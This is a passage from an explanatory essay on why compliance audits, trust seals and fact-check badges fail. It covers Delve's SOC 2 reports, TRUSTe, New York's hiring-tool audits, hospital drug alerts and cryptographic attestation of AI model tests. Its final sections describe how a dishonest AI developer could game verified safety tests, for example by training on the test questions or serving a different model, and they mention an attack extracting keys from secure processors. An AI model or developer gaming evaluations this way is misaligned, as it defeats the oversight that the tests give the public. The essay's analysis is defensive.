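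The writer admits that the customer knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it had no time to rewrite them, and that it said nothing when the software used those policies to answer a buyer's security questions.

### Delve's reply

In *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denies that it issues reports or produces fake evidence. It calls itself an automation platform that collects information for independent, licensed auditors, who test the controls and sign the final reports. Delve says that customers may bring their own auditor and are responsible for correcting its ready-made minutes and policies, which are starting points. It also says that companies following the same standard will naturally end up with similar reports.

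That last point is partly right. Two payroll providers can sensibly use the same control, and an auditor can test it the same way at both. Standard lists of controls also save small companies a lot of money. But standard controls don't explain identical results, especially about whether anyone had left the company.

A stronger defence is that the leaked files were drafts, which auditors may have corrected before signing. This is harder to accept because Delve says that customers first get a draft report to edit and that auditors "next" test the controls. A draft written before testing could properly contain the company's description and its list of controls, but not genuine test results. The results may have been only placeholders, but blank fields would have been much safer, because a busy auditor can sign a ready-made pass without doing anything but has to fill in a blank. The signed reports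 and the auditors' working papers would show how often the placeholders remained in the final versions.

In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Karun Kaushik conceded that Delve grew quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company was removing some audit firms from its network and halting all automation that touched the auditors' work. It also offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, and promised to label its templates more clearly. These changes are sensible, and the halt to automation targets the part of the process that DeepDelver had attacked, but they are not an admission that earlier reports were false.

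Kaushik also blamed a cyberattack, saying that someone bought Delve's product under false pretences and copied its audit-tracking spreadsheet. This may be true and could matter in court, but it only explains how the documents got out, and it implies that the spreadsheet was real.

### Professional and legal consequences

Delve lost the backing of Y Combinator, the start-up programme it went through in 2024. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that co-founder Selin Kocalar called this "parting ways", and that both founders again denied the allegations in a video on 3 April. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on the allegations. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class action, but this is unconfirmed.

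The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, has concentrated on the audit firms that perform SOC 2 examinations. These firms undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect a selection of their work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) reports that in May the AICPA told reviewers how to handle mass-produced reports. Examinations that are not tailored to each client, and so have identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, do not meet professional standards.

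Reviewers often can't tell from a single report that it was written from a template. The AICPA therefore advises reviewers who see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, to compare several reports, often about five. In February, before DeepDelver's post, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman had already told the Journal of Accountancy that anyone could compare five reports from some firms and find them "all exactly the same", apart from the logo.

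From June, AICPA staff planned to contact reviewers before the reviewers inspected firms with SOC 2 clients. A firm that does badly may have to take follow-up action, such as changing its quality controls or having an outsider check completed work, according to the Journal of Accountancy. These steps would mainly improve future reports, and a customer who already relies on a bad report may never hear about the finding.

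AICPA's *Proposal to Revise Process for Ethics Enforcement and Peer Review* (2026) would also move many complaints about audit work from ethics investigations to the firm's current or next peer review. The AICPA expects this change to correct problems faster. It could work well for an honest firm that made mistakes, but it seems too gentle for one that signed reports without doing the tests. Pawlicki notes that people who sign such reports without a licence, or without enrolling in peer review, are breaking state law, so the states may have to deal with the worst cases. The AICPA has separately proposed updates to the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

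### Why paid certifiers become lenient

An auditor who gives bad news risks losing the client. Suppose a firm has 100 clients who each pay $10,000 a year, and strict testing would produce 20 unfavourable opinions. If 15 of those clients then move to a more relaxed firm, strictness costs $150,000 a year. If the relaxed firm has a 2 per cent chance each year of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed

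$150,000 / 0.02 = $7.5 million

before leniency stopped paying. Many auditors are strict anyway, because they value their reputation or simply want to do the job properly, and Pawlicki maintains that most SOC reports are sound. But clients who want an easy examination will look for the firms that offer one.

Software vendors can make this pressure much worse. A firm that disappoints one client ordinarily loses one fee, but if most of its clients come from a single vendor, it could lose nearly all of them. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) warns auditors about concentrated referrals, deadlines set by vendors, and packages in which the vendor also decides the audit fee. It also warns against advertisements that guarantee a "100% pass rate". A vendor could keep that promise only by turning unsound companies away or passing them.

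DeepDelver says Delve told them that none of its customers had ever failed an audit. Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, then dropped to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a penetration test included, after the customer mentioned a competitor. It is hard to see how that price could cover much independent testing.

Buyers could correct this imbalance by reading the reports, and some do. DeepDelver found that quite a few large companies just ticked a box without looking at the report or the trust page. Others asked to see the penetration test, and the writer's company lost several deals as a result. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) quotes Jeff Brown, one of the research firm's experts, who thinks customers' willingness to accept ready-made evidence shows how much the market had prioritized speed. A start-up that only needs to satisfy buyers who don't read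 the report has little reason to pay for a better audit.

Financial auditing has the same weakness, despite much closer supervision. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the accountant Blake Oliver recalls the accounting firm BF Borgers, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged with fabricating audit documentation in more than 1,500 filings. Inspectors had found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 audits they examined. Oliver doubts that anyone is watching SOC 2 reports for private companies as closely. Accountants who do expensive examinations have an interest in criticising cheap ones, but they could still be right about the incentives.

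The best evidence on those incentives comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over the legal limit for particulates, but the true figure was 59 per cent. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass, and the plants went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to payment alone.

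### Website trust seals

Leniency can weaken a badge and also attract the people who most need one. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) tests this with TRUSTe, a company that earned its money from the websites whose privacy practices it certified. The paper compares TRUSTe's list of certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service whose software visited websites, downloaded their programs and gave each site a new email address to see how much spam arrived.

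Among roughly half a million popular sites, SiteAdvisor rated 5.4 per cent of those with TRUSTe's seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of those without it. In odds, the comparison is

(94.6/5.4) / (97.5/2.5) = 0.45

Because so few sites had the seal, this is also roughly its pass ratio. A visitor who saw the seal should have lowered their estimate of the odds that the site was trustworthy by more than half.

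Simple sites that collect no personal data have no use for a privacy seal and few chances to misbehave, which could make uncertified sites look better as a group. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison for complex commercial sites only, and the certified ones still did worse. TRUSTe also looked mainly at privacy policies, so a site could qualify while honestly disclosing practices that most visitors would hate. That narrow scope partly excuses TRUSTe, but few visitors would have known about it. The same study found that BBBOnline, a rival seal with stricter requirements, was a mildly good sign. TRUSTe's seal failed Spence's condition for a useful signal because bad sites could get it as easily as good ones.

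In November 2014, TRUSTe settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). TRUSTe had told the public it rechecked certified sites every year. The FTC alleged that it skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and 2013, while the sites kept their seals. The FTC also accused TRUSTe of letting customers describe it as a non-profit after it had become a business. TRUSTe said it had missed fewer than a tenth of the reviews due. It paid $200,000, or less than $200 per missed review, which may well be less than the reviews would have cost.

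### New York City's audits of hiring software

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to choose among candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Nobody can fail this audit, whereas TRUSTe could refuse to grant a seal.

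The main result is the impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most. If a tool advances 200 of 500 men and 90 of 300 women, the rates are 40 and 30 per cent, and the impact ratio for women is

0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

US federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer may publish a ratio of 0.25 and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a published ratio could help a rejected candidate sue. The check might therefore influence employers through the risk of lawsuits and public embarrassment, but only if they publish the results.

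Most employers seem to have published nothing. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have been breaking the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment and lets each employer decide whether its tool does. An employer that lets a recruiter make the final decision may conclude that it needs no audit. The researchers chose the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer that has published nothing is exempt or ignoring the law.

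The city was not much better at telling them apart. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and received two in the first two years. Candidates are unlikely to complain about software that nobody has told them about. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to test it, three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

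The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and each day counts separately, so the total could be large if the law were enforced.

Publishing a ratio without a minimum has some advantages. A small employer may have too few applicants for a reliable ratio, and a cut-off could ban a tool that is fairer than the recruiters it replaced. But without a minimum, the law's effect depends entirely on people seeing the ratios.

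### accessiBe's promise of automatic compliance

The companies in these cases sold or displayed the result of a check, and accessiBe also sold a repair. Its product, accessWidget, is code that a business adds to its website, where AI is supposed to find and fix barriers for people with disabilities. The company claimed this would make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard, and keep it compliant as the site changed.

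Software can easily detect that a photograph has no description for blind visitors, and an AI model can now write one. It is harder to check whether the description gives a shopper the detail that matters, or whether someone can get through an entire checkout using only a keyboard. When Britain's Government Digital Service built a web page with more than 140 deliberate accessibility barriers in 2017, the best automated checker found about 40 per cent of them. AI has improved enormously since then, but a promise to fix every website would need very strong evidence.

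In a complaint announced in January 2025, the FTC alleged that accessiBe's accessWidget had failed to make basic elements such as menus, headings, tables and images compliant on some customers' sites. It also accused accessiBe of presenting paid reviews as independent opinions, so customers who looked for a second source may have found the company's own advertising. accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million, and the FTC made the order final in April 2025. Because the case was settled, no court tested the allegations.

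A shop owner who bought the widget to avoid an accessibility lawsuit usually couldn't tell whether it had worked, and remained legally responsible if it hadn't. Under the order, accessiBe may still sell the widget, but it may not claim that its automated products make a website compliant unless it has the evidence to prove it.

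## Making a failed check stop the action

Employers in New York City can publish a poor impact ratio and keep using the same hiring software, and websites kept their TRUSTe seals after TRUSTe skipped their reviews. Binding checks are meant to prevent this by blocking an action unless the check passes. Programmers have used them for years, and hospitals have measured how doctors respond when a computer blocks an order.

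### The procedure

1. Before running the check, write down what counts as a pass and what will happen after each verdict.
2. Run the check on the exact version that will go out. Any later change cancels the verdict.
3. Set the publishing system to hold every item that has not passed. That includes items for which the check crashed or could not open a file.
4. Accept an override only from a named person outside the team that produced the item, with a written reason and an expiry date.
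5. Enter every override in a log.
6. Review the log on fixed dates, and find out whether each item released by override was in fact sound.

The first step stops a team from deciding that whatever score it got is good enough. The Washington Post's public account of its AI podcasts gives no pass mark, and neither does OpenAI's account of its blocking alignment evaluation, so outsiders can't tell whether either organization set one before seeing the results. The fourth step takes the decision away from people who have spent weeks on the item and want it published. The expiry date keeps a single exception from becoming permanent.

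### An article with one failed quotation

Suppose the local news site's article on hospital waiting times contains six quotations. The site requires each to match a recording or document word for word. Software checks version 12 of the article, including the headline, and five quotations match. The sixth quotes the hospital's chief executive as saying "We failed our patients this winter", but the recording has "We may have failed some patients this winter", so the publishing system holds the article.

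Usually the reporter will correct the quotation, which creates version 13. The software then checks the whole article again, because the headline may still be based on the old wording. The delay is a few minutes.

But perhaps the reporter believes the quotation is right. The chief executive repeated the point more bluntly in a second, unrecorded call, and the reporter took notes. Neither the reporter nor the editor who commissioned the article can sign the override. The duty editor reads the notes, tries the hospital's press office without success, and decides to publish.

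| Log entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Item | Waiting-times article, version 12 |
| Verdict | Quotation 6 does not match the recording |
| Reason for override | Said in a second call at 2.15 pm; duty editor has read the notes |
| Signed by | The duty editor, by name |
| Expires | Noon tomorrow |

If the hospital has not confirmed the words by noon, the override lapses. The site then replaces the quotation with the recorded version and adds a correction, or a second editor signs a new override. Without a deadline, nobody would have much reason to ring the hospital again once the article was out. The override covers only quotation 6 in version 12, so adding a paragraph would send the article back through the check.

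If the recording had been unreadable, the software would have returned no usable result, and the system would still have held the article. Someone would then have had to find a backup or ask the chief executive to confirm the words.

Suppose the log shows 20 overrides after three months. If 18 of those quotations proved correct, the software is probably too strict, and the site could let reporters submit notes of a second call as a source. If 8 proved wrong, the duty editors are approving overrides too easily. The newsroom can use either finding even if the site never publishes the log.

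### Required checks in software

Many programmers store and review their code on GitHub. A team usually keeps its main version on a protected branch and merges changes into it when they are ready. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains how a team can make an automated test a required status check, so that nobody can merge a change until the test passes. Tests that aren't required still report their results, but they don't block merging.

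| Part of the procedure | What GitHub offers | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | A change must be up to date with the main version before merging | A team can choose a looser setting, and problems may appear after the merge |
| Hold by default | Required checks must pass | "Skipped" and "neutral" count as passing |
| Outside approval | Someone other than the author of the latest edit must approve it | Optional |
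| Limited overrides | A team can apply the rules to administrators too | By default, administrators are exempt |
| Genuine verdict | A team can accept verdicts from one named app only | Otherwise, anyone who can edit the code can set a verdict |

Counting "skipped" as a pass can be sensible in software, because a change to the user manual doesn't need the database tests. It would be a mistake for a fact-checker, because a reader who sees the badge will assume the check took place. The exemption for administrators lets someone repair a broken website in the middle of the night. But in a small team the administrator is often the author, so the person who wants the change can also waive the test.

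### Which warnings Google's programmers acted on

Google has tried both warnings and blocks on a large scale. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) describes the company's experience with static analysis, in which software looks for faults in code without running it.

In 2006 Google began scanning its code every night and listing the results on a dashboard. The scans found hundreds of bugs, but few programmers visited the dashboard. In May 2009 the company set aside a week for the warnings, and hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473. They filed bug reports for 1,746, but programmers fixed only 640, or 16 per cent of those reviewed. Many of the faults were real but not important enough to fix.

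Another team at Google was adding checks to a compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run. The team found that programmers ignored compiler warnings, so it made the new checks produce errors, which stop the program from being built. Before switching on each error, the team searched Google's entire codebase and fixed every existing case, so programmers were blocked only when they introduced a new fault. A similar check for another programming language catches the kind of date-formatting mistake that once caused a large Twitter outage.

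Google allows a check to stop a build only if it produces no "effective false positives", meaning warnings that programmers see but don't act on, even if the fault is real. One check correctly flagged a misused function, but about once a week a programmer complained that it was wrong. The complaints stopped when the team rewrote the message to explain the rule. A newsroom would have the same problem if its software reported "quotation 6 failed" without showing the two versions of the quotation side by side.

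Less certain warnings appear as comments during code review, when a colleague must approve the change. Up to 10 per cent of these may be effective false positives. In January 2018 reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, and programmers and reviewers clicked "Not useful" about 250 times, or roughly 5 per cent of the total. If "Not useful" clicks exceed 10 per cent for one analyser, Google switches it off until its creators improve it.

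These comments are advisory, yet programmers fix thousands of the faults every day. It probably helps that reviewers usually withhold approval until the author has dealt with every comment, and that the warning arrives while the author is still working on the code. Google changed the timing, wording and accuracy of its warnings as well as how binding they were, so we can't tell from its experience how much of the improvement came from blocking alone.

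### How doctors respond to drug alerts

Hospitals provide better measurements. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, software can warn that the drug may interact badly with another one the patient takes. With a soft stop, the doctor can dismiss the warning and continue. A hard stop blocks the order, or allows it only after a significant step such as calling a pharmacist.

Doctors dismiss most soft stops. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) pooled earlier studies in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and estimated that doctors override 79.8 per cent of drug interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent. Another meta-analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated 90 per cent.

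Many of these overrides are good decisions. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often and judged 68 per cent appropriate. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that this share ranged from 29.4 to 100 per cent across studies. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may also dismiss an alert and then act on it, for example by ordering a heart tracing. A high override rate is therefore a reason to investigate an alert, but it doesn't prove that doctors are careless.

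Too many pointless alerts can hide the important ones. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.4 million alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh, where doctors overrode 95.2 per cent. Four-fifths of the alerts warned of duplicate drugs. A doctor who made up a 9 mg dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could set off several of them. Only 0.3 per cent were drug allergy alerts, and doctors overrode 91 per cent of those. Pharmacists reviewed 37 of these overrides and judged 14 inappropriate.

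Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, estimated the effect of extra alerts from the records of 112 clinicians in and around New York. Each additional reminder per visit went with a 30 per cent drop in the likelihood of accepting any reminder. If that held for three extra reminders, acceptance would fall to

0.7³ = 0.34

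or about a third of its original level. Acceptance also fell as more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. Clinicians with more alerts may have had more complicated patients, so the alerts may not explain the whole drop, although the researchers adjusted for patients' illnesses.

Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, found that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One of them warned that nobody had verified a new patient's medications. Staff overrode it 99 per cent of the time, partly because it appeared whenever a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished. The hospital could find such faults only because it kept a record of overrides and asked the people involved about them.

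### A trial of a nearly hard stop

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals that tested the effect of having the computer block orders for two drugs together. The drugs were warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. The trial began in August 2006 with nearly 2,000 doctors and nurse practitioners.

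In the intervention group, anyone who tried to combine the drugs saw a message that this was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic, and the order did not go through. Clinicians could bypass the block by phoning a pharmacist or by stating in the alert window that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the control group, the hospital kept its usual practice of having a pharmacist phone the clinician about the risk.

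| | Nearly hard stop | Pharmacist's phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts, or orders that would have triggered one | 194 | 148 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 57% | 13.5% |
| Patients with delayed or missed treatment linked to the alert | 4 | Not applicable |

The block worked about four times as well as the phone call. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, but a difference remained at the end.

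The hospital's ethics board stopped the trial after six of its planned seven months. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others waited one and three days for warfarin. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four was harmed. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the alert would help that it questioned whether withholding the alert from the control group was ethical.

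On these figures, the block prevented about 84 reorders that the phone call would not have prevented:

194 × (0.57 − 0.135) = 84

The 84 amount to 21 for each patient whose treatment suffered. Strom and Schinnar consider it unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. That depends on how many of the 84 would have led to serious bleeding, which the trial didn't measure. Some clinicians may also have reordered the drug after the ten minutes were up.

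A better override might have avoided some of the delays. The message told clinicians who urgently needed the antibiotic to contact the pharmacy. It told those who wanted to prescribe warfarin to discontinue the antibiotic first, but gave them no contact for urgent cases. Half of the affected patients were waiting for warfarin.

A second trial by the same group suggests that an extra click is not enough. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested alerts about warfarin and a class of common painkillers on 1,963 clinicians. Some saw a standard alert and others saw one that required a response. Clinicians dropped the order after 28 per cent of the standard alerts and 25 per cent of the stricter ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. The two trials used different drugs and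 control groups, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, this result gives newsrooms little reason to expect much from making editors click "I have read this warning".

A check that changes what people do may still not prevent harm. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies with 43,413 patients. Alerts roughly doubled the odds of the desired change in prescribing, but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The estimate for harmful interactions ranged from a 44 per cent reduction in the odds to a 34 per cent increase, so a benefit is possible. To find out whether its check works, a news site should count the errors that reach readers, not only the articles it held.

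### When blocking is worth the delay

A simple rule compares the two kinds of cost. If *p* is the probability that a flagged item has a real fault, *H* is the harm the fault would do and *C* is the cost of the delay, then an organisation should block when

p × H > C

Suppose 2 per cent of a site's quotations are wrong, and the software flags 90 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones. It would flag 18 wrong quotations and 49 right ones out of every 1,000, so *p* is 18/67, or 27 per cent. The table uses that figure for two of its four examples. All the amounts are invented.

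| Flagged item | p | Harm | Expected harm | Cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation in a feature article | 27% | £2,000 | £540 | £50 | Block |
| Quotation that accuses someone of a crime | 5% | £100,000 | £5,000 | £50 | Block |
| Clumsy sentence | 50% | £10 | £5 | £50 | Warn |
| Quotation in an urgent flood warning | 27% | £2,000 | £540 | £10,000 | Warn |

The harm caused by a delay depends partly on how the check is designed. The site could publish the flood warning immediately and hold back only the disputed quotation, which would do almost no harm. A duty editor who answers the phone within five minutes also makes the delay from a strict check much shorter. If nobody can sign an override until Monday, the same check may do too much harm to keep.

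The rule needs correcting because a false alarm not only causes delay but also makes people less likely to take the next alarm seriously. For the feature article, the rule favours blocking whenever *p* exceeds 50/2,000, or 2.5 per cent. At that level, editors would deal with 39 false alarms for every real fault, and they would soon sign overrides without reading them. This helps to explain why Google's limits for its own checks are much stricter than a simple comparison of costs would require.

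The rule also assumes that everyone would ignore a mere warning. Suppose instead that the editors know their sources well. After a warning, they hold 95 per cent of the quotations that really are wrong and publish all the sound ones. Compared with that, a block would prevent another £27 of expected harm per flag:

0.05 × 0.27 × £2,000 = £27

A block would also delay the roughly 74 per cent of flagged items that the editors would otherwise publish at once, at a cost of about £37 per flag. These editors are better off with an advisory check. A block makes more sense if editors behave like the clinicians in Philadelphia, who went ahead after most of the pharmacists' calls.

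### Satisfying the check without fixing the fault

A block gives people a reason to get past the check by the easiest route. The reporter with the failed quotation could remove the quotation marks and write that the chief executive admitted failing patients. The software would find only five quotations, all accurate, and pass the article with the same false claim in it. An editor who compared the failed and passed versions would quickly notice this. The site could also have someone check a few passed articles by hand each week, since a log of overrides contains only cases where people admitted that the check had failed.

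Written reasons can also become meaningless. The hospitals in Riyadh required doctors to choose a reason for each override. In 37.7 per cent of cases they chose "no overridden reason selected", and in another 43.3 per cent "physician approved override", which only restates what happened. Doctors typed their own reason 13,461 times, and 68 per cent of those entries were nonsense, such as "Gjgfh".

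The doctors in Philadelphia could have abused their system just as easily by claiming that the antibiotic was to prevent pneumonia, but they gave that reason for only seven alerts in the trial. The number of alerts probably explains much of the difference, since people have time to answer 194 alerts honestly over six months, but not millions. Clear rules may help too. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on hospital drug-dispensing cabinets, links higher override rates to confusion about when staff may override.

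People also write better reasons if someone reads them. At one American hospital group, a student happened to read the comments doctors had typed when dismissing alerts, which revealed five malfunctioning alerts, according to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*. Aaron and Wright, in *Cranky comments*, then searched such comments for signs of irritation and found many more faults than they had expected. They recommend that hospitals regularly read all override comments where possible. An angry note from a duty editor about the quotation software would also be worth reading, because it might point to a fault.

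### When to start with a warning

An advisory check is usually better when a fault would do little harm, when delay is dangerous, or when the people who receive the verdict know more than the software. It is also the right way to introduce a new checker, because nobody yet knows how often it is wrong.

The news site could first run its quotation software on last year's articles and count the false alarms, much as Google tests a new check on its existing code. It could then show reporters the flags as warnings for a few months and fix the problems they complain about most. If nearly all the remaining flags point to real errors, the site can start to block flagged articles, perhaps beginning with direct quotations, which a recording can confirm or refute. Checks that depend on judgment, such as whether a headline is fair, could remain warnings permanently, and the site would then have to state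 on its badge which checks can stop an article.

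## Disclosure, outside auditors and legal duties

Staff at the local news site can open the override log and see whether a failed quotation check delays publication. Readers see only "AI fact-checked" under the headline. The site could explain on the badge what happens when an article fails, but readers would still have to take its word for it. Technical records, outside auditors and laws can each make readers less dependent on the site's word.

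### What to disclose with a badge

The words "AI fact-checked" could link to a record like the one below. It covers the version of the hospital article that the duty editor released with one unconfirmed quotation. All the figures in the record are invented.

| What to disclose | Why it matters | Entry for this article |
|---|---|---|
| Item and version | Someone may have edited the article after the check | Waiting-times article, version 12, including the headline |
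| Check and version | Different software finds different errors | Quotation software 3.1, which compares quotations with recordings |
| Threshold, and when the site set it | A site could lower the bar after seeing the result | Every quotation must match word for word; set on 1 September |
| Verdict | A badge alone doesn't distinguish a pass from a fail | Fail: five of six quotations match |
| Number of attempts | Repeated attempts can make a pass less reliable | One on this version, two on earlier ones |
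| Failures and overrides | They show whether a fail stops anything | Quotation 6 released by the duty editor until noon tomorrow. In the past three months, 160 of 900 articles failed; staff corrected 140 and released 20 by override, of which 2 proved wrong |
| Who ran it and who paid | Either may want a pass | The site ran the check and pays the software company a yearly fee |

Hardly anyone will study a table before reading the news, so the line under the headline should give the main facts:

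> Software compared the six quotations in this article with recordings. Five matched, and our duty editor approved the sixth based on a reporter's notes. We hold articles with unmatched quotations until an editor signs for them.

This is a much weaker claim than "AI fact-checked". Readers can tell that the software never looked at the waiting times themselves. In the experiment on verified accounts, people factored in a badge's rules when the researchers explained them, so some readers would probably use the extra detail.

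With the record of past failures, an outsider can take all the items that failed and work out how many the organisation released as they were, with nobody signing for them:

share ignored = failed items released unchanged and without an override / all failed items

The share is 0 for a binding check, close to 1 for a decorative one, and can be anywhere in between for an advisory one. It is 0 here because staff either corrected or signed for all 160 articles. If editors had published 90 of them unchanged, readers would know that a fail stopped fewer than half.

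A dishonest site could invent these figures, but an auditor could test them by planting errors. With the owner's consent and without the newsroom's knowledge, the auditor would alter quotations in five drafts and withdraw any draft that was about to appear. If the software catches 90 per cent of wrong quotations and the block works, the chance that all five get through is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. If all five did get through, either the block isn't working or the software is far worse than the site believes. Both would be worth knowing.

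Honest disclosure can hurt the organisation that makes it. A site that reports 160 failures looks worse to many readers than a rival that reports none, even if the rival never checks anything. This is a good argument for requiring the same disclosures from everyone who uses a badge.

### How an attestation ties a result to an item

An attestation makes some kinds of cheating much harder. It usually relies on a hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. If someone changes one comma in an article, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to create two files with the same hash.

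For the hospital article, the process would be:

1. The software calculates the hash of version 12.
2. It writes a record with the hash, its own version number, the threshold, the verdict and the time.
3. Whoever runs the check signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use a matching public key to confirm that the owner of the secret key signed exactly this record.
4. The signer adds the record to a public log.

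The log's operator pairs up the hashes of all the entries, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, called the root, is left. Changing or deleting any entry changes the root. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries, the operator has to supply only about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Web browsers already use logs like this to catch forged website certificates. Outsiders need to save and compare the roots, because otherwise a dishonest operator could show different logs to different people.

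The site can also use the log to prove when it set its threshold. It publishes a hash of the decision rule before the check and the rule itself afterwards, so anyone can confirm that the two match. If the rule is very short, the site should add random characters before hashing it, because otherwise a stranger could hash every likely threshold from 1 to 100 and see which hash matches.

If the site logged every verdict and every publication, readers outside the newsroom could spot a check that doesn't bind by searching the log for articles published after a fail without a signed override. The site might leave out a failed run, so it should log each run before it starts. An abandoned run would then appear as an entry with no verdict. The log still can't reveal a trial run on a private copy of the software. For tests of AI models, an outside body can largely solve this by keeping the questions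 secret and running every attempt itself.

### Testing a private model

AI developers rarely let outsiders copy their best models. Two technical methods let a developer show that a test ran on a particular model without handing the model over.

One is a cryptographic proof. The developer publishes a commitment, similar to a hash, to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). For each test question, it produces a zero-knowledge proof that the model with those weights produced the stated answer. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

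It may seem odd that someone could check a calculation without repeating it. Most of the work inside a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer says that A × B = C, where each table has 10,000 rows and columns. Multiplying them by the ordinary method takes about a trillion steps. A checker can instead choose a random list of zeros and ones, *r*, and test whether

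A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes about 300 million steps. If C is wrong, the test catches the error at least half the time, so 20 tests with different lists miss it less than once in a million. Zero-knowledge proofs use more elaborate random tests and also hide the numbers. But producing a proof usually takes far more computing than running the model, which is a serious obstacle for the largest models.

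Secure hardware is much faster. Some processors have a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip hashes the test software and the model inside that area and signs the result with a key from the manufacturer. An outsider can then confirm which test ran on which model.

The outsider has to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that nobody has tampered with the chip. In 2025 an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, including keys that Intel chips use to sign such records. The equipment cost less than $1,000, but the attack required physical access to the machine. An AI developer that runs its own data centre has that access, so the test would be safer on a machine in someone else's building.

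### What a dishonest developer can still do

Even a flawless proof may not give the public what it needs. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) examines cryptographic and statistical methods for verifying claims about AI when outsiders have limited access. These methods require researchers to turn a complicated governance problem into something a computer can represent. Paris and colleagues argue that the assumptions behind this step contain systematic fallacies, that dishonest developers can exploit the resulting loopholes, and that the public may trust a process that doesn't deserve it.

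Suppose a developer proves that the model with a certain hash scored 95 per cent on a safety test. The proof could be sound even if the developer trained the model on the test questions, serves customers a different model, or serves the same model with different standing instructions. The test may also have little to do with the harm that customers worry about. None of this requires forging a hash or a signature. The false refutation of Fermat's Last Theorem similarly attached a correct proof to the wrong statement.

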